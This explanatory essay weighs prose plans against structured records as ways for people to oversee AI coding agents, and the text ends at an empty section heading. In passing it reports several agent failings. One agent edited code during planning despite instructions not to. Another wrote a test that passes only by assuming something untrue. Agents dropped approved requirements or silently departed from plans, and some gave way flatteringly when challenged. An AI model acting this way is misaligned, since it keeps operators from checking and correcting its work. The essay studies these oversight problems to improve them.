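# Prose plans and structured state views in human oversight of AI agents

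## What an agent's plan is and what an operator has to check in it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. Much of the work people give agents is programming. For example, someone asks for a feature that lets a website's users restore what they deleted. The agent searches the existing code, changes a dozen files, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. The operator is the person who gives an agent its task and is responsible for the result.

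An agent carrying out a request decides many things that the operator never mentioned. It assumes facts about the existing program, and it picks one approach where several would work. Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026) describes a common result: the agent changes many files before the operator realises that they had a different approach in mind, so the code works but isn't what they wanted. Many operators therefore ask for a plan first. The plan is usually prose, often a page or two long, and the question is whether the operator can tell from it what the agent assumed and what it chose.

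In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI treat checking an agent's plan as a communication problem. They argue that users must be able to check both that they have understood the agent's plan and that the agent has understood them. Stating their goals is not enough, in their view, because the agent may misread or ignore those goals.

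### How plan mode works

Plan mode is a setting in which a coding agent investigates and writes a plan, and edits the code only after the operator approves the plan. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the developer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined the version in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found it simpler than he had expected.

Planning begins when the operator presses a key combination or the agent enters planning mode by itself. The software then adds instructions to the model's input. Under these instructions, the agent may write no file except the plan, and it must not change settings or run any command that alters the system. The instructions also set out four phases. The agent first reads the relevant code and asks the operator questions. It then designs an approach. Third, it compares the design with the original request and resolves any remaining questions.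 Fourth, it writes the final plan.

The plan is a Markdown file, plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Ronacher found no structure in it beyond the text. When the agent decides the plan is finished, it calls a tool that shows the file to the operator for approval. If the operator approves, the agent reads the file from disk and starts working from it.

Ronacher found that the agent kept its editing tools during planning, contrary to what he had supposed, and that only repeated reminders stopped it from using them on the code. Anthropic now documents a firmer rule, under which Claude Code blocks edits to the source until the operator approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the operator has made it possible to bypass permission checks. At the approval prompt, the operator can accept the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, where a second model reviews its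 actions (new sessions now start in this mode by default). The operator can also accept the plan and review each edit, or send the agent back to planning with a note on what to change. To correct the plan directly, the operator can press a key to open it in a text editor. Each answer at the prompt applies to the whole plan, and the prompt does not mark any sentence as needing a second look.

The main coding agents all gained a plan mode within about a year. Anthropic released Claude Code for general use in May 2025, and it had plan mode by 24 June, when Anthropic listed improvements to it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, added one in early October 2025, according to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI switched plan mode on by default in its agent, Codex, at the start of February 2026. Microsoft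 added planning to Visual Studio in 2025 and a separate Plan agent in May 2026.

Agent makers describe similar planning routines and recommend them for similar work. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. Cursor's *Plan Mode* also recommends it for tasks that touch many files and features that could be built in several valid ways, and advises users to skip the plan for quick or familiar changes. So operators mainly see plans for tasks that require the most guesses and choices from the agent.

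### Assumptions, decisions, tradeoffs and open questions

An **assumption** is something the agent takes to be true and relies on in its work. A **decision** is a choice the agent made between available options. A **tradeoff** is what a decision gives up to gain something else. An **open question** is a choice not yet made, or a fact not yet known, that the operator may need to settle.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent for a spreadsheet of all orders, updated every night. The agent assumes that every price in the database is in euros. If some are in dollars, the totals will be wrong. It also decides to rebuild the whole file each night instead of adding only the new orders. The tradeoff is that rebuilding takes longer but picks up corrections to old orders. Whether cancelled orders belong in the spreadsheet is an open question, since the owner never said and it can't be determined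 from the code.

The assumptions, decisions and open questions in a plan call for different kinds of checking. The operator can test whether an assumption is true by looking at the database or the code, or by asking a colleague who knows. They judge a decision by how well it suits them rather than by whether it is true, and for that they need to know what the alternatives were and what drawbacks each had. Open questions need answers, which often only the operator can give.

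Open questions can also get settled before anyone raises them. The program has to do something with cancelled orders, so if nobody asks what it should do, the agent's code will settle the question. The result then looks like a decision, though quite possibly nobody noticed making it.

False assumptions can cause serious problems, and the evidence against them may be somewhere the agent cannot look. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that agents write for them. One described a plan that relied on a connection to other software. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another pointed out that some constraints exist only in somebody's head. A plan that misses such a constraint reads as smoothly as a sound one, because the agent has no sign that anything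 is missing.

The instructions that Ronacher found in Claude Code cover the four kinds of content unevenly. They tell the agent twice to put questions to the user, which helps with the open questions that the agent notices. Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models asked fewer clarifying questions than people do. The instructions also tell the agent to include only the recommended approach in the final plan, so an operator who reads it may not see the options the agent rejected or the tradeoff between them. The passages that Ronacher reproduces contain no instruction to list assumptions.

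### A made-up plan for deleting and restoring bookmarks

The following plan is invented for illustration. It is for a bookmark manager, a website where people save links, sort them into lists and share some of the lists. The operator has asked for a way to delete bookmarks and restore them later.

> **Plan: delete and restore**
>
> Add a `deletedAt` column to the bookmarks table and a migration that leaves it empty for existing rows. Change the delete endpoint in `routes/bookmarks.ts` to fill in the column and keep the row. Update the list queries to skip rows that have a `deletedAt` date; search picks up the change from the database, so the search code stays as it is. Add a Trash page that shows deleted bookmarks, including those from shared lists, each with a Restore button that clears the date. Add a nightly job, next to the existing clean-up jobs, that permanently removes bookmarks after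 14 days in the Trash. Write tests for deleting, restoring and the nightly job, then run the full test suite and the type checker.

The method is sound and common. When a user deletes a bookmark, the program now marks it with a date and hides it instead of erasing it immediately, and restoring the bookmark means removing the date. Most of the text specifies which edits the agent should make and where. An operator could approve nearly all of it without much thought, but three points deserve closer attention.

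The assumption that "search picks up the change from the database" is in the second half of a sentence about list queries. Many programs keep a search index, a separate copy of the text arranged for fast lookup. If this program has one that doesn't exclude rows with a deletion date, deleted bookmarks will keep appearing in search results. The operator can check this by reading the code that updates the index, but the plan doesn't show whether the agent read that code or guessed.

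The agent chose the 14-day wait before deletion, but the plan presents it as if it were part of the request. A longer wait gives users more time to change their minds, while a shorter one deletes their data sooner, which they may have wanted when they pressed Delete. The operator's privacy policy may already set a period.

The open question is harder for the operator to find because it is an omission. The Trash page shows bookmarks from shared lists, each with a Restore button, but the plan has no rule about who may press it. If one member restores a link that another deleted, some users will be grateful and others annoyed, and the problem may be more serious if the link was deleted for a reason.

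The tests at the end offer little protection. The agent would write the tests and the code from the same understanding of the task, so the tests would confirm that bookmarks vanish after 14 days and come back when someone presses Restore, but none would cover search.

The example resembles a task from a study by Felder and colleagues, who asked developers to plan "Recoverable Delete" for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. Deleted bookmarks had to stay out of search, but automatic clean-up was optional, so the developers and their agents could decide whether to have a retention period.

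### The two readers of a plan

Felder and colleagues describe a plan as both a long, detailed instruction for the agent that will carry it out and a proposal that an engineer checks and then accepts or sends back. The agent needs the full list of edits, the commands and the details of the code. The engineer has to decide whether the change is the right one. The 14 days matter to that decision, while the name of the file with the delete endpoint is nearly useless.

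Claude Code's instructions to the agent call for a plan that is "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively". These two demands are hard to meet together, and harder as the task grows. Bansal and colleagues describe the same difficulty for agents in general: users given too little information cannot verify what an agent does, but reviewing too much wears them out.

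The plan files that Abubakar and colleagues found seem to serve the agent more than the operator. The researchers searched 36,710 public software projects for plan files in the folders that Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini would use, and found 85, in ten projects. The files averaged 876 words, about seven times the length of the bookmark plan, and the longest ran to 5,227. Of the 85 files, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 on file locations and 40 on testing. Only 21 had a section on constraints and decisions, and none of the researchers' nine categories of guidance was for assumptions or open questions. One developer contributed 67 of the files, so the counts largely reflect one person's habits, though steps remained the most common content when the researchers set the largest project aside. They advise toolmakers to provide sections for steps, locations and tests by default.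 Those sections would help the agent, but an operator looking for the agent's guesses would still have to read the whole plan.

Anthropic's lesson for software teams, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, similarly tells engineers to keep revising a plan until someone who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. This is a good test of whether the plan is complete enough to carry out, but it does not test whether the premises are true. The lesson's sample plan includes a warning that a service accepts only 50 requests a second, and a reader cannot tell from the plan where that number came from. The lesson also advises engineers to ask the agent what the change could break, which step carries the most risk and which options it passed over. An operator needs these answers, and the engineer has to ask the agent for them.

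There are three main positions on whether this should change, and how. Defenders of the prose plan say that a text a person can read through, correct and keep is still the best place to catch a misunderstanding before it turns into code. Advocates of structured state views want assumptions, decisions, open questions or the parts of the program itself shown as separate, labelled items. The search index, the 14 days and the right to restore would each have their own entry. Others would show the operator less and settle the few choices that matter in short exchanges as the agent works.

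## The case against long generated plans

Critics of plan mode argue that an operator's approval is poor evidence that anyone checked the agent's assumptions. They point out that generated plans are long and use the same tone for choices the agent weighed and defaults it never considered. Operators therefore skim the plans and approve assumptions they may never have noticed.

### Why operators miss what is in the plan

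Cieślak and Appleton (2026) of GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, complain in *Chopin* that terminal-based agents display 3,000-word plans as static text and that most tools let the operator only accept or reject them. An operator who objects to several parts has to remember all the objections while reading and then type them into one chat box. Three thousand words is more than three times the average length of the plan files Abubakar and colleagues found.

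Length makes a plan slow to review, but a uniform tone is a more serious problem because even a patient reader can't tell where to look. The developer Roland Leth (2026) writes in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* that in a plan from Claude Code, "a considered choice and an arbitrary one arrive in the same tone". Leth tends to end up tidying what is on the page and leaving the agent's overall approach unchanged.

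Leth's example comes from an app called Reckon. The agent proposed keeping the user's list of categories in the app's settings, which is the obvious place. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. Settings don't sync, so the categories wouldn't either, and the list had to move into the app's main data. That change required a way to delete categories recoverably, a step to fill in the list on first use, and a record of the default category that would survive renaming. The original proposal was correct for a single device, so proofreading it would not have revealed the problem. Leth thought to ask about a second device because of past work on apps that sync.

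*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. An operator is building a website to manage conference paper submissions, and the agent's plan includes a line about hiding reviewers' names from authors. The operator approves the plan without noticing that the agent has chosen single-blind review, or that the site could also hide authors' names from reviewers. The researchers blame a long document that buries the decision and an interface that makes accepting the easiest option.

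According to *Unsupervised Work* (2026), an essay by the developer of the coding agent Acolyte, all operators skim plans by looking at the headings, checking that the first and last steps sound right, and hoping the middle is fine. This is one developer's impression. The interviews that Felder and colleagues held with ten practitioners before building their planning tool, Waypoint, are better evidence.

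Nine of the ten participants worked at large software companies and one was a student. In calls of 30 to 45 minutes, the researchers asked when they requested plans, how they read them and when they rejected them. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent or passing straight through the review. Five, including four of those six, had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One participant read at most a page before accepting a plan, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another had confirmed so many of the agent's requests that pressing Enter had become a habit.

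Interviews with ten people from the researchers' own professional networks can't show how common skimming is, and half an hour is a modest loss. But the admissions are probably honest, because people have little reason to make themselves look careless in front of an interviewer. One of the programmers who tried Kasibatla and colleagues' tasks similarly admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." This person thought of all the stages a paper goes through and all the roles a user can have only after a session with Claude Code, when a questionnaire asked what the finished program did.

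### Five problems from the Waypoint interviews

Felder and colleagues identified five problems from their interviews, including shallow review. They also found that a plan's soundness depends on information that the plan does not show. The network restriction recorded only in another team's wiki is an example of such information. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood their request but not whether its proposal would work, which was especially hard to judge in unfamiliar code. One participant said their main blind spot was "whether the right context was set".

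Giving feedback was awkward because participants revised plans through chat and had to describe which part they meant. One had a plan with several numbered lists that each restarted at 1, and another had to search hundreds of lines in the terminal. One had resorted to writing comments in the plan file and telling the agent to look for them.

Approving a plan also did not ensure that the agent followed it. One participant watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code. Some participants wanted to consult the reasons for a change weeks or months later, but those reasons could be lost along with the session in which the agent planned it.

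Of these problems, only shallow review has much to do with the plan's length. A half-page plan can depend on a restriction that nobody wrote down where the agent could find it, and the agent can depart from a short plan as easily as from a long one.

Approving a plan after a quick look is not always careless. Participants often did so because they could reverse the change later or expected to inspect the result. One spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the change in the plan. Each gave the change their attention at one stage. The concern is an operator who skims the plan because they expect to read the code, but then skims the code too because they already approved the plan.

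### Whether approval can make things worse

*Unsupervised Work* argues that a plan the operator has only skimmed is worse than no plan. An agent constantly makes small choices, such as whether to create a new file or extend an existing one. Each choice works, so nobody questions it, and the program gradually ends up with a structure that no one chose. On this view, plan mode moves the same choices into a document. An operator who skimmed the plan and later dislikes the code wonders whether they already agreed to it, and is less likely to object than someone who never saw a plan.

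The essay describes two incidents from Acolyte. In one, the agent added retries and alternate paths throughout the program, quietly changing its behavior. In the other, the agent passed messages between parts of the program as loose text where a structured format would have been safer, and undoing this took nearly a week. Both are good examples of silent choices, but the essay does not trace either to an approved plan, so they illustrate the problem that plan mode is meant to catch. The claim that approval discourages later objections is plausible, but the essay gives no example of it.

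In Leth's example, Reckon's screens did not let a user reach the last step of a certain flow without answering a required question. The agent nevertheless presented a missing answer at that step as a situation the app had to handle, and argued well for its solution. Leth decided what should happen in that situation three times, in three different forms. The agent also wrote a test that passed every time, but it could pass only by creating the situation that the real screens ruled out. The test therefore lent support to a decision based on a false premise. After the first agreement, both Leth and the agent treated that premise as settled, and Leth found the mistake only by going back to the point before that agreement.

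Reading a plan closely and objecting to it doesn't fully solve this either. Leth reports that when someone challenges a point the agent had right, the agent usually concedes and argues that the new position is better. An operator who objects to a plan and gets a revised one therefore can't be sure the revision is an improvement.

Tim Kellogg (2026) makes a different complaint in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*. Kellogg gave 10 to 15 job candidates the same practical interview, in which they had to build a small web application and could use any AI tools. The more time candidates spent planning, the longer and more complex their implementation was, a correlation Kellogg calls "almost perfect".

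This observation is uncontrolled, since the candidates chose how long to plan, and Kellogg publishes no measurements. Less experienced candidates may have planned longer, or ambitious ones may have wanted more features, and in either case planning would not be the cause of the complexity. Kellogg admits to not knowing the reason, but suspects that a person and an agent draw each other towards elaborate designs because they discuss technologies when the agent needs to learn who will use the program and what tends to break. Even if that is right, it is not evidence about skimming, because these candidates may have been thoroughly involved in their plans.

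### The Nuanced case

Several of these critics have an alternative planning tool of their own. Ayman Nadeem, founder and chief executive of a small company called Nuanced, criticises a tool she built herself. In *Plan mode is dead* (2026), Nadeem recalls believing earlier that year that planning would become the most important part of building software with AI. She built a desktop coding app, also called Nuanced, around that idea.

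Agents could write thousands of lines of code in minutes, and Nadeem often had a product before she had consciously made any decisions about it. She could find no clear trail from her request through the agent's decisions to the code and its behaviour, even with the plan modes she tried. The plan scrolled out of view as the conversation went on, and she copied pieces of it into new messages to revise it.

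In Nuanced, the user talked through an idea in a chat, and the system pointed out ambiguities and decisions that needed the user's input. The chat produced a specification, or spec, a long, structured document that was kept as the project developed. The agent then implemented the spec, and Nadeem intended the app to carry the user's intentions through to reviewing and verifying the code.

Early users showed "surprisingly little appetite for that spec", and Nadeem gives four reasons. The first is that she had confused planning with a plan. She still sees value in thinking a problem through before building, but she had mistakenly assumed that a large document recording that thinking would be valuable too.

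Models also got better at exploring a large program and making reasonable assumptions about it. They could reliably make more decisions alone, which left fewer for the user and reduced the need for her interface. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), which translated the essay, quotes a sympathetic reply from someone who said they worked on Claude Code and now used plan mode less because the model better understood a task's purpose.

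The third reason is that no one wants to read AI-generated text. The specs recorded important decisions and a lot of context that seemed useful, but Nadeem found their pacing and heavy structure hard to read, and her eyes "kept glazing over". Her company added a Spec Tour that walked users through the important parts, but this put more text on the screen. She questions what the full document was for if people needed a shorter version before they could use it.

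Finally, Nuanced divided a continuous process into stages. Users chatted, answered questions, and then received, reviewed, revised and approved a spec before the agent wrote any code for them to review. Nadeem observes that people usually understand part of a problem, try something, and change their minds when they see the result, but her app made them finish thinking before they could try anything. She also regrets having separate modes for planning and building, because users had to decide whether each task was worth planning before they began it.

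She concludes that plan modes were meant to give the agent precise instructions and help people understand what they were building. She thinks better models are making such instructions unnecessary. Understanding matters more than ever, she believes, but a plan is the wrong way to achieve it, and she now prefers to work through decisions in conversation.

The essay carries some weight because Nadeem had every reason to want the spec to succeed, but it is one company's account of its own failure. She doesn't say how many people used the app, opened the spec or took the tour, and a user who disliked the long document may also have disliked the stages around it. Many other developers have adopted specifications. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public software projects, nearly all of them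 begun in 2025 or later. An agent can draft such a file in minutes, so the count doesn't show whether people read the specs they produce.

Her point about better models also applies to only some decisions. In the bookmark example, a more capable agent would probably look for a search index before assuming that search picks up deletions from the database. But even that agent couldn't find in the code how long the owner wants to keep deleted bookmarks if the owner has never said.

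### What a shorter plan would cure

These accounts mix up three complaints: plans are too long, machine-written text is tiring to read, and nothing marks the agent's guesses. Shortening the plan would fix the first, and the participant who stops after a page would reach the end. But it would do little about unmarked guesses. The bookmark plan is only about 125 words long, yet an operator could easily miss all three points that need checking. Any sensible cut would keep the line about hiding reviewers' names, since it describes something the program must do.

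Shortening a plan can also harm the agent's work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), developers reported that agents misread goals and overlook constraints when a plan leaves too much out, and that it is hard to know in advance how much guidance an agent needs. The 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed between May and September 2026 similarly reported that specs made agents more reliable but added time to planning and review. One answer to Nadeem's question about the full document is therefore that the agent may still need it, even if the operator doesn't. In that case, it would make sense to shorten only what the operator reads and leave the agent's instructions unchanged.

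A shorter plan contains less of the writing that Nadeem found tiring, but what remains is no better written. An operator could ask for plainer prose, which would make the plan more pleasant to read but not necessarily easier to check, because fluent writing can invite approval. In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる*, the Japanese developer Takeuchi (2026) admits to approving plans without much thought because they were long but looked plausible. Those plans followed no fixed standard, so the approach changed from task to task, and the agent rewrote functions that the program already had. Takeuchi blames the missing standard more than plan mode itself.

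Marking the guesses does not require giving up prose. The agent could have opened the bookmark plan like this:

> I have assumed that search reads directly from the database, but I haven't checked. You didn't say how long to keep deleted bookmarks, so I chose 14 days. Who should be able to restore a bookmark that someone else deleted from a shared list?

An operator can read this in fifteen seconds, and it covers all three points. It is shorter than the original plan, but it works because of what the agent chose to include. So the critics' best argument is against plans that mix guesses with instructions, and it applies equally to short and long plans. Felder and colleagues responded by giving assumptions and decisions their own labelled entries. But Nadeem already found the text "overly structured", so more labels might not have satisfied her users.

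Either remedy depends on the agent recognising that it has made an assumption. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to prove that xv6, a small operating system, works correctly. The agents made implicit assumptions about the goal, the constraints and what the code was supposed to do, and the researchers found it infeasible to review them all, especially when one agent directed many others. A bad assumption could block a proof without anyone knowing why. The researchers therefore had the agent write a status document at each stopping point, then gave the document to a fresh agent and asked it to explain the state of the project, the problems and its own plan. Reading the document for hidden assumptions and questioning the new agent often exposed the one that was blocking the proof.

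## The case for a written plan

Defenders of written plans mainly argue that an operator who checks a plan can correct the agent's understanding before the agent acts on it, when only text has to change. Many of them dislike long generated plans as much as the critics do. Most are developers describing their own working habits, so much of the evidence is personal experience.

### Finding a wrong premise before it becomes code

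The developer Boris Tane (2026) writes in *How I Use Claude Code* that the agent must never write code until Tane has approved a written plan. In Tane's experience, the worst failures are changes that work in isolation but break the system around them. For example, new code may ignore an existing cache or duplicate something the program already does. Without a plan, the agent typically makes a reasonable but wrong assumption and builds on it for 15 minutes, and Tane then has to undo a chain of changes.

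Tane first asks the agent for a written report on how the relevant part of the program works, and corrects it before any planning begins. The agent then writes a plan with the approach, code samples, the files to change and the tradeoffs. If the agent has misunderstood the program, the mistake should show up in the report, before the agent has designed anything around it.

The bookmark plan's assumption about search was badly placed and easy to miss, but writing it down was still useful. If the agent had gone straight to coding, the assumption would have been even harder to notice, because a code review shows the lines that changed and none of the search code had. When an assumption leads an agent to leave something unchanged, the plan may be the only place where that assumption appears.

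A plan can also show the operator what they have overlooked. The developer Simon Willison (2025) gives a model the code and a description of a new feature, then asks for an implementation plan, which usually costs 15 cents or less. The plans are rarely quite right, but they often point to necessary changes in parts of the code he hadn't considered.

Changing a plan is also easy. In one of Tane's examples, the agent planned to store a visibility setting on each item in a list. Tane added a short note to the plan saying that the setting belonged on the list itself, since making a list public makes everything in it public. Making the same correction after implementation would have meant changing the database and all the code that used the setting.

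Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and has an obvious interest in it, also revises a plan with the agent until it is right. According to InfoQ (2026), Cherny then lets the agent edit without asking permission, and the agent can usually finish in one attempt. Tane dislikes Claude Code's built-in plan mode and keeps plans in separate Markdown files, so Tane's account defends written plans rather than plan mode.

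The time saved depends on the size of the task. Some practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues sent small changes directly to the agent because planning could slow them down. But one recalled that early attempts to work without a plan produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review". An operator who skips the plan still has to check the work afterward, and may have far more to check.

### Reasons, exceptions and a record of approval

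Prose can explain a decision and say when it doesn't apply. Suppose the operator adds this to the bookmark plan:

> Keep deleted bookmarks for 14 days, but erase them at once if the user closes their account, because our privacy policy promises that.

A field labelled "retention period" would hold the number 14 but not the promise behind it. That reason is useful when the agent runs into something nobody foresaw. If the agent discovers that nightly backups also contain the bookmarks of closed accounts, it can infer from the promise that the backups matter, which it could not do from the number.

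Tane's notes often give the reason for a change. In one, Tane explains that another part of the program already retries failed jobs, so the planned retry code is redundant and the agent should remove it. A form could have a free-text box for such explanations, but the operator would still have to read prose.

An approved plan also records an agreement. In its lesson for software teams, Anthropic tells engineers to store the approved plan with the code, log each revision and who accepted it, and send riskier changes to a technical lead or architect. Reviewers later compare the finished code with the plan. If the implementation has to depart from the plan, the engineer updates the plan and the code together.

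*Write and checkout the plan*, a guide for developers, recommends putting the plan in its own pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared project. Colleagues can then discuss the architecture and tradeoffs before anyone writes code, and the implementation goes in a second pull request. People and agents can later read the stored plan to learn why the program works as it does, and the plan has a space for what the team learned after building the program. Takeuchi gave up plan mode but still keeps written records of design decisions.

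If someone later asks who chose 14 days, a stored plan can show who accepted the text, but not whether that person noticed the number.

### How defenders keep plans readable

The simplest answer to the complaint about length is to tell the agent to write less. Matt Pocock, in *My AGENTS.md file for building plans you actually read*, recommends two rules for a file of standing instructions that the agent reads in every session. The first is:

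> Make the plan extremely concise. Sacrifice grammar for the sake of concision.

The first sentence sets the aim. The second permits fragments, so the agent can drop articles, connecting words and polite introductions. Pocock's other rule is that the agent should end each plan with "a list of unresolved questions to answer, if any". Putting the questions at the end lets the operator find them without searching the plan. Asking for them prompts the agent to hand over choices it might otherwise make silently, and "if any" lets it leave the list empty instead of inventing questions.

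Under these rules, the bookmark plan might look like this:

> I'll add a `deletedAt` column and a migration for it. Deleting a bookmark will set the date, and lists will skip bookmarks that have one. Search will stay unchanged. I'll also add a Trash page with a Restore option, a nightly job that purges bookmarks after 14 days, and tests. We still need to decide who can restore bookmarks deleted from shared lists and whether 14 days is right.

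This is much easier to review, and two of the three important points are now questions. But the search assumption is harder to catch. The original plan gave a reason for leaving search alone, and a reader who knew about a separate search index could have seen that the reason was wrong. "Search unchanged" gives no reason, and the agent wouldn't list search as unresolved because it believes it has the answer. Pocock's rules work well for questions the agent knows are open, but cutting the connecting words can also remove the agent's premises.

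Plannotator (2026), which makes a tool for commenting on agents' plans, recommends shortening only the routine parts of a plan and putting the choices a person might want to change near the top. A plan should list every file only when that detail sets a boundary or prevents a known mistake. Plannotator also suggests starting with a small piece of work that tests the assumption most likely to ruin the plan. For the bookmark site, the agent could delete one bookmark in a test copy and search for it, which would provide better evidence than a statement in the plan.

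An agent asked for its blind spots may produce a polished list that misses the real problem, because it can search only the evidence it has access to.

*Write and checkout the plan* recommends matching a plan's length to the project's complexity, and its author removes repetition by hand. Yet the guide's template has ten main headings and a twelve-item checklist that runs from access control to translation. The template has places for tradeoffs and technical decisions but no heading for assumptions. A document that has to serve as a proposal, a set of instructions and a permanent archive is hard to keep short.

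Tane accepts a detailed plan and makes it easier to correct. Tane opens the file in an editor, writes comments beside the passages they concern, and tells the agent to address them all but not to implement anything yet. Some comments are only two words, such as "not optional" beside a setting that the agent had marked as optional. Tane repeats this cycle one to six times. Commenting in the file avoids having to describe a passage in chat, which Felder and colleagues' participants found awkward. The file also stays intact when a conversation grows too long and the software replaces the earlier parts of the conversation with a summary.

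This takes a lot of work, and Tane's corrections depend on what Tane already knew. Someone who didn't know that another part of the program retried failed jobs would have had no reason to object to the planned retry code. Written comments help experts pass on what they know, but are much less useful to an operator working in unfamiliar code.

### Whether a plan improves the agent's work

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested how written instructions affect agents that fix bugs. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source system, with four language models, mostly on 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. They analysed 16,991 trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's runs, though a later count in the paper gives 21,120.

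The standard plan had four phases: finding the relevant code, writing a test that reproduced the bug, fixing the code, and checking the fix. With this plan, the agent resolved 38% to 65% of the bugs, depending on the model. The researchers then removed the plan, left out a phase, added phases, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

All four models resolved fewer bugs without a plan, and repeating the plan during the work improved their results. Plans with a missing phase generally hurt results more than having no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out checking the fix, because it submitted faulty repairs that it would otherwise have caught. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for part of the overall drop, because it began to produce malformed commands when the plan changed. But it also did this when the researchers merely added a summary at the end, so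 its failures are weak evidence about the quality of a plan.

Even the standard plan sometimes hindered the agents. Each model fixed some bugs only without it, although this pattern held consistently across repeated runs for only 4 to 16 bugs per model. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, but the agent wrote an incorrect test and then kept trying to satisfy it. Without that instruction, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug.

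The researchers also scored how closely each run followed its plan. The score is the cube root of three numbers multiplied together: the share of planned phases that appeared, the share in the right order, and a number that falls when the agent adds other kinds of work. An agent that found the code and changed it, but skipped both kinds of testing, would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or about 0.63 overall. Successful runs scored significantly higher for two of the models. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) also found higher scores in successful runs. These results don't prove that following the plan caused the success. GPT-5 mini's successful runs tended to score slightly lower, apparently because it skipped steps on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

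These results support the claim that written directions affect an agent's work, and suggest that a poor plan can be worse than none. But the plan in these experiments was a general method for fixing any bug. It contained no assumptions about a particular program, and no operator reviewed it, so the study can't show that reading and approving a plan leads to better software.

It also gives Nadeem some support. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already tended to work in roughly the standard order, and they did only slightly worse without the plan. As models learn good habits, operators may have less need to write those habits down. Two months before Nadeem's essay, Plannotator's makers had argued that better models need "shorter instructions, not less planning". They cite an analysis by Anthropic of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made most of the planning decisions and the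 agent made most of the execution decisions. On this view, a plan for a better model can leave out the routine steps but must still specify what the operator wants.

### Understanding and approval

Some replies to Nadeem on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, defended plan mode as a way to understand a program. Jiqizhixin reports that one developer still found it clearly valuable for large codebases and complex tasks because it lets people examine the agent's strategy and design before work begins. Without that step, the developer argued, people gradually lose their understanding of the code, code review becomes a formality, and the program ends up bloated and hard to maintain. The developer worried most about less skilled colleagues who appear more productive but never learn how the system works.

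The argument is plausible because a reviewer who doesn't know the intended design can do little more than check that the code looks tidy and passes its tests. But it assumes that people read the plan, and operators can also approve a plan without reading it. Less skilled developers are also less able to tell whether a proposed design will work.

Even the commenter from Claude Code who sympathised with Nadeem saw a need for explanations. For complex changes to core systems, this person sometimes asks the agent to explain the change and its alternatives in a document, diagram or interactive demonstration, and attaches it to the pull request for colleagues.

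An early trial at Atlassian, which makes project management software, shows that approving a plan is weak evidence of understanding it. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a tool based on GPT-4 that the company gave to its own engineers. An engineer chose a task, and HULA identified the files to change and wrote a plan for each. The engineer could edit the plan or ask for another, and had to approve it before HULA would write the code.

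Over two months in 2024, engineers tried HULA on 663 tasks. It produced plans for 527, and the engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. HULA then generated code for 376 of these tasks, but engineers opened pull requests for only 95 and merged 56. In a survey of 109 people who had used the tool to generate code, 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted people and the approval rate counted plans, but the survey suggests a much lower opinion of the plans than the approval rate does.

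The approval rate is hard to interpret because engineers had to approve a plan to get the code. An engineer who doubted the plan could approve it just to see the result, then throw the code away. Engineers could also correct a plan before approving it, so the 82% may include plans that were wrong at first. The other 18% may include people who simply stopped using the tool, since the researchers counted anyone who didn't continue as having dropped out.

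The researchers did not report how long engineers spent reading or which errors they found. An engineer who approved every plan unread would have a 100% approval rate, and so would one who carefully read a series of good plans. To tell them apart, researchers would have to put known errors into the plans and count how many each engineer caught.

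## The case for structured records of assumptions and decisions

A reviewer of a prose plan has to find the agent's guesses before judging them. Advocates of structured records want the agent to identify them instead, by listing each assumption and decision as a separate item with its evidence and current status. An operator with only five minutes can then skip the uncontroversial edits and focus on the points that need judgement.

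A structured plan can still leave out assumptions. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a draft standard for connecting agents to code editors, an agent can send its plan as a Markdown document or as a list of steps. Steps are easy to scan, but as Felder and colleagues point out, they show what the agent intends to do without showing which parts rest on guesses. The bookmark plan could become a list that includes "update the list queries" but omits the assumption about search.

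From the 1980s, researchers built design-rationale systems, in which designers recorded the issues they faced, the alternatives and their criteria for choosing. These systems often failed in practice. Felder and colleagues connect this to Jonathan Grudin's observation that shared tools fail when the people who do the extra work aren't the ones who benefit. Designers had to write everything down, while the people who read the records later benefited. An agent can draft the record and leave the operator to check it. But reading still takes time, and because an agent can write records with little effort, it can easily write too many.

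### What a Waypoint plan contains

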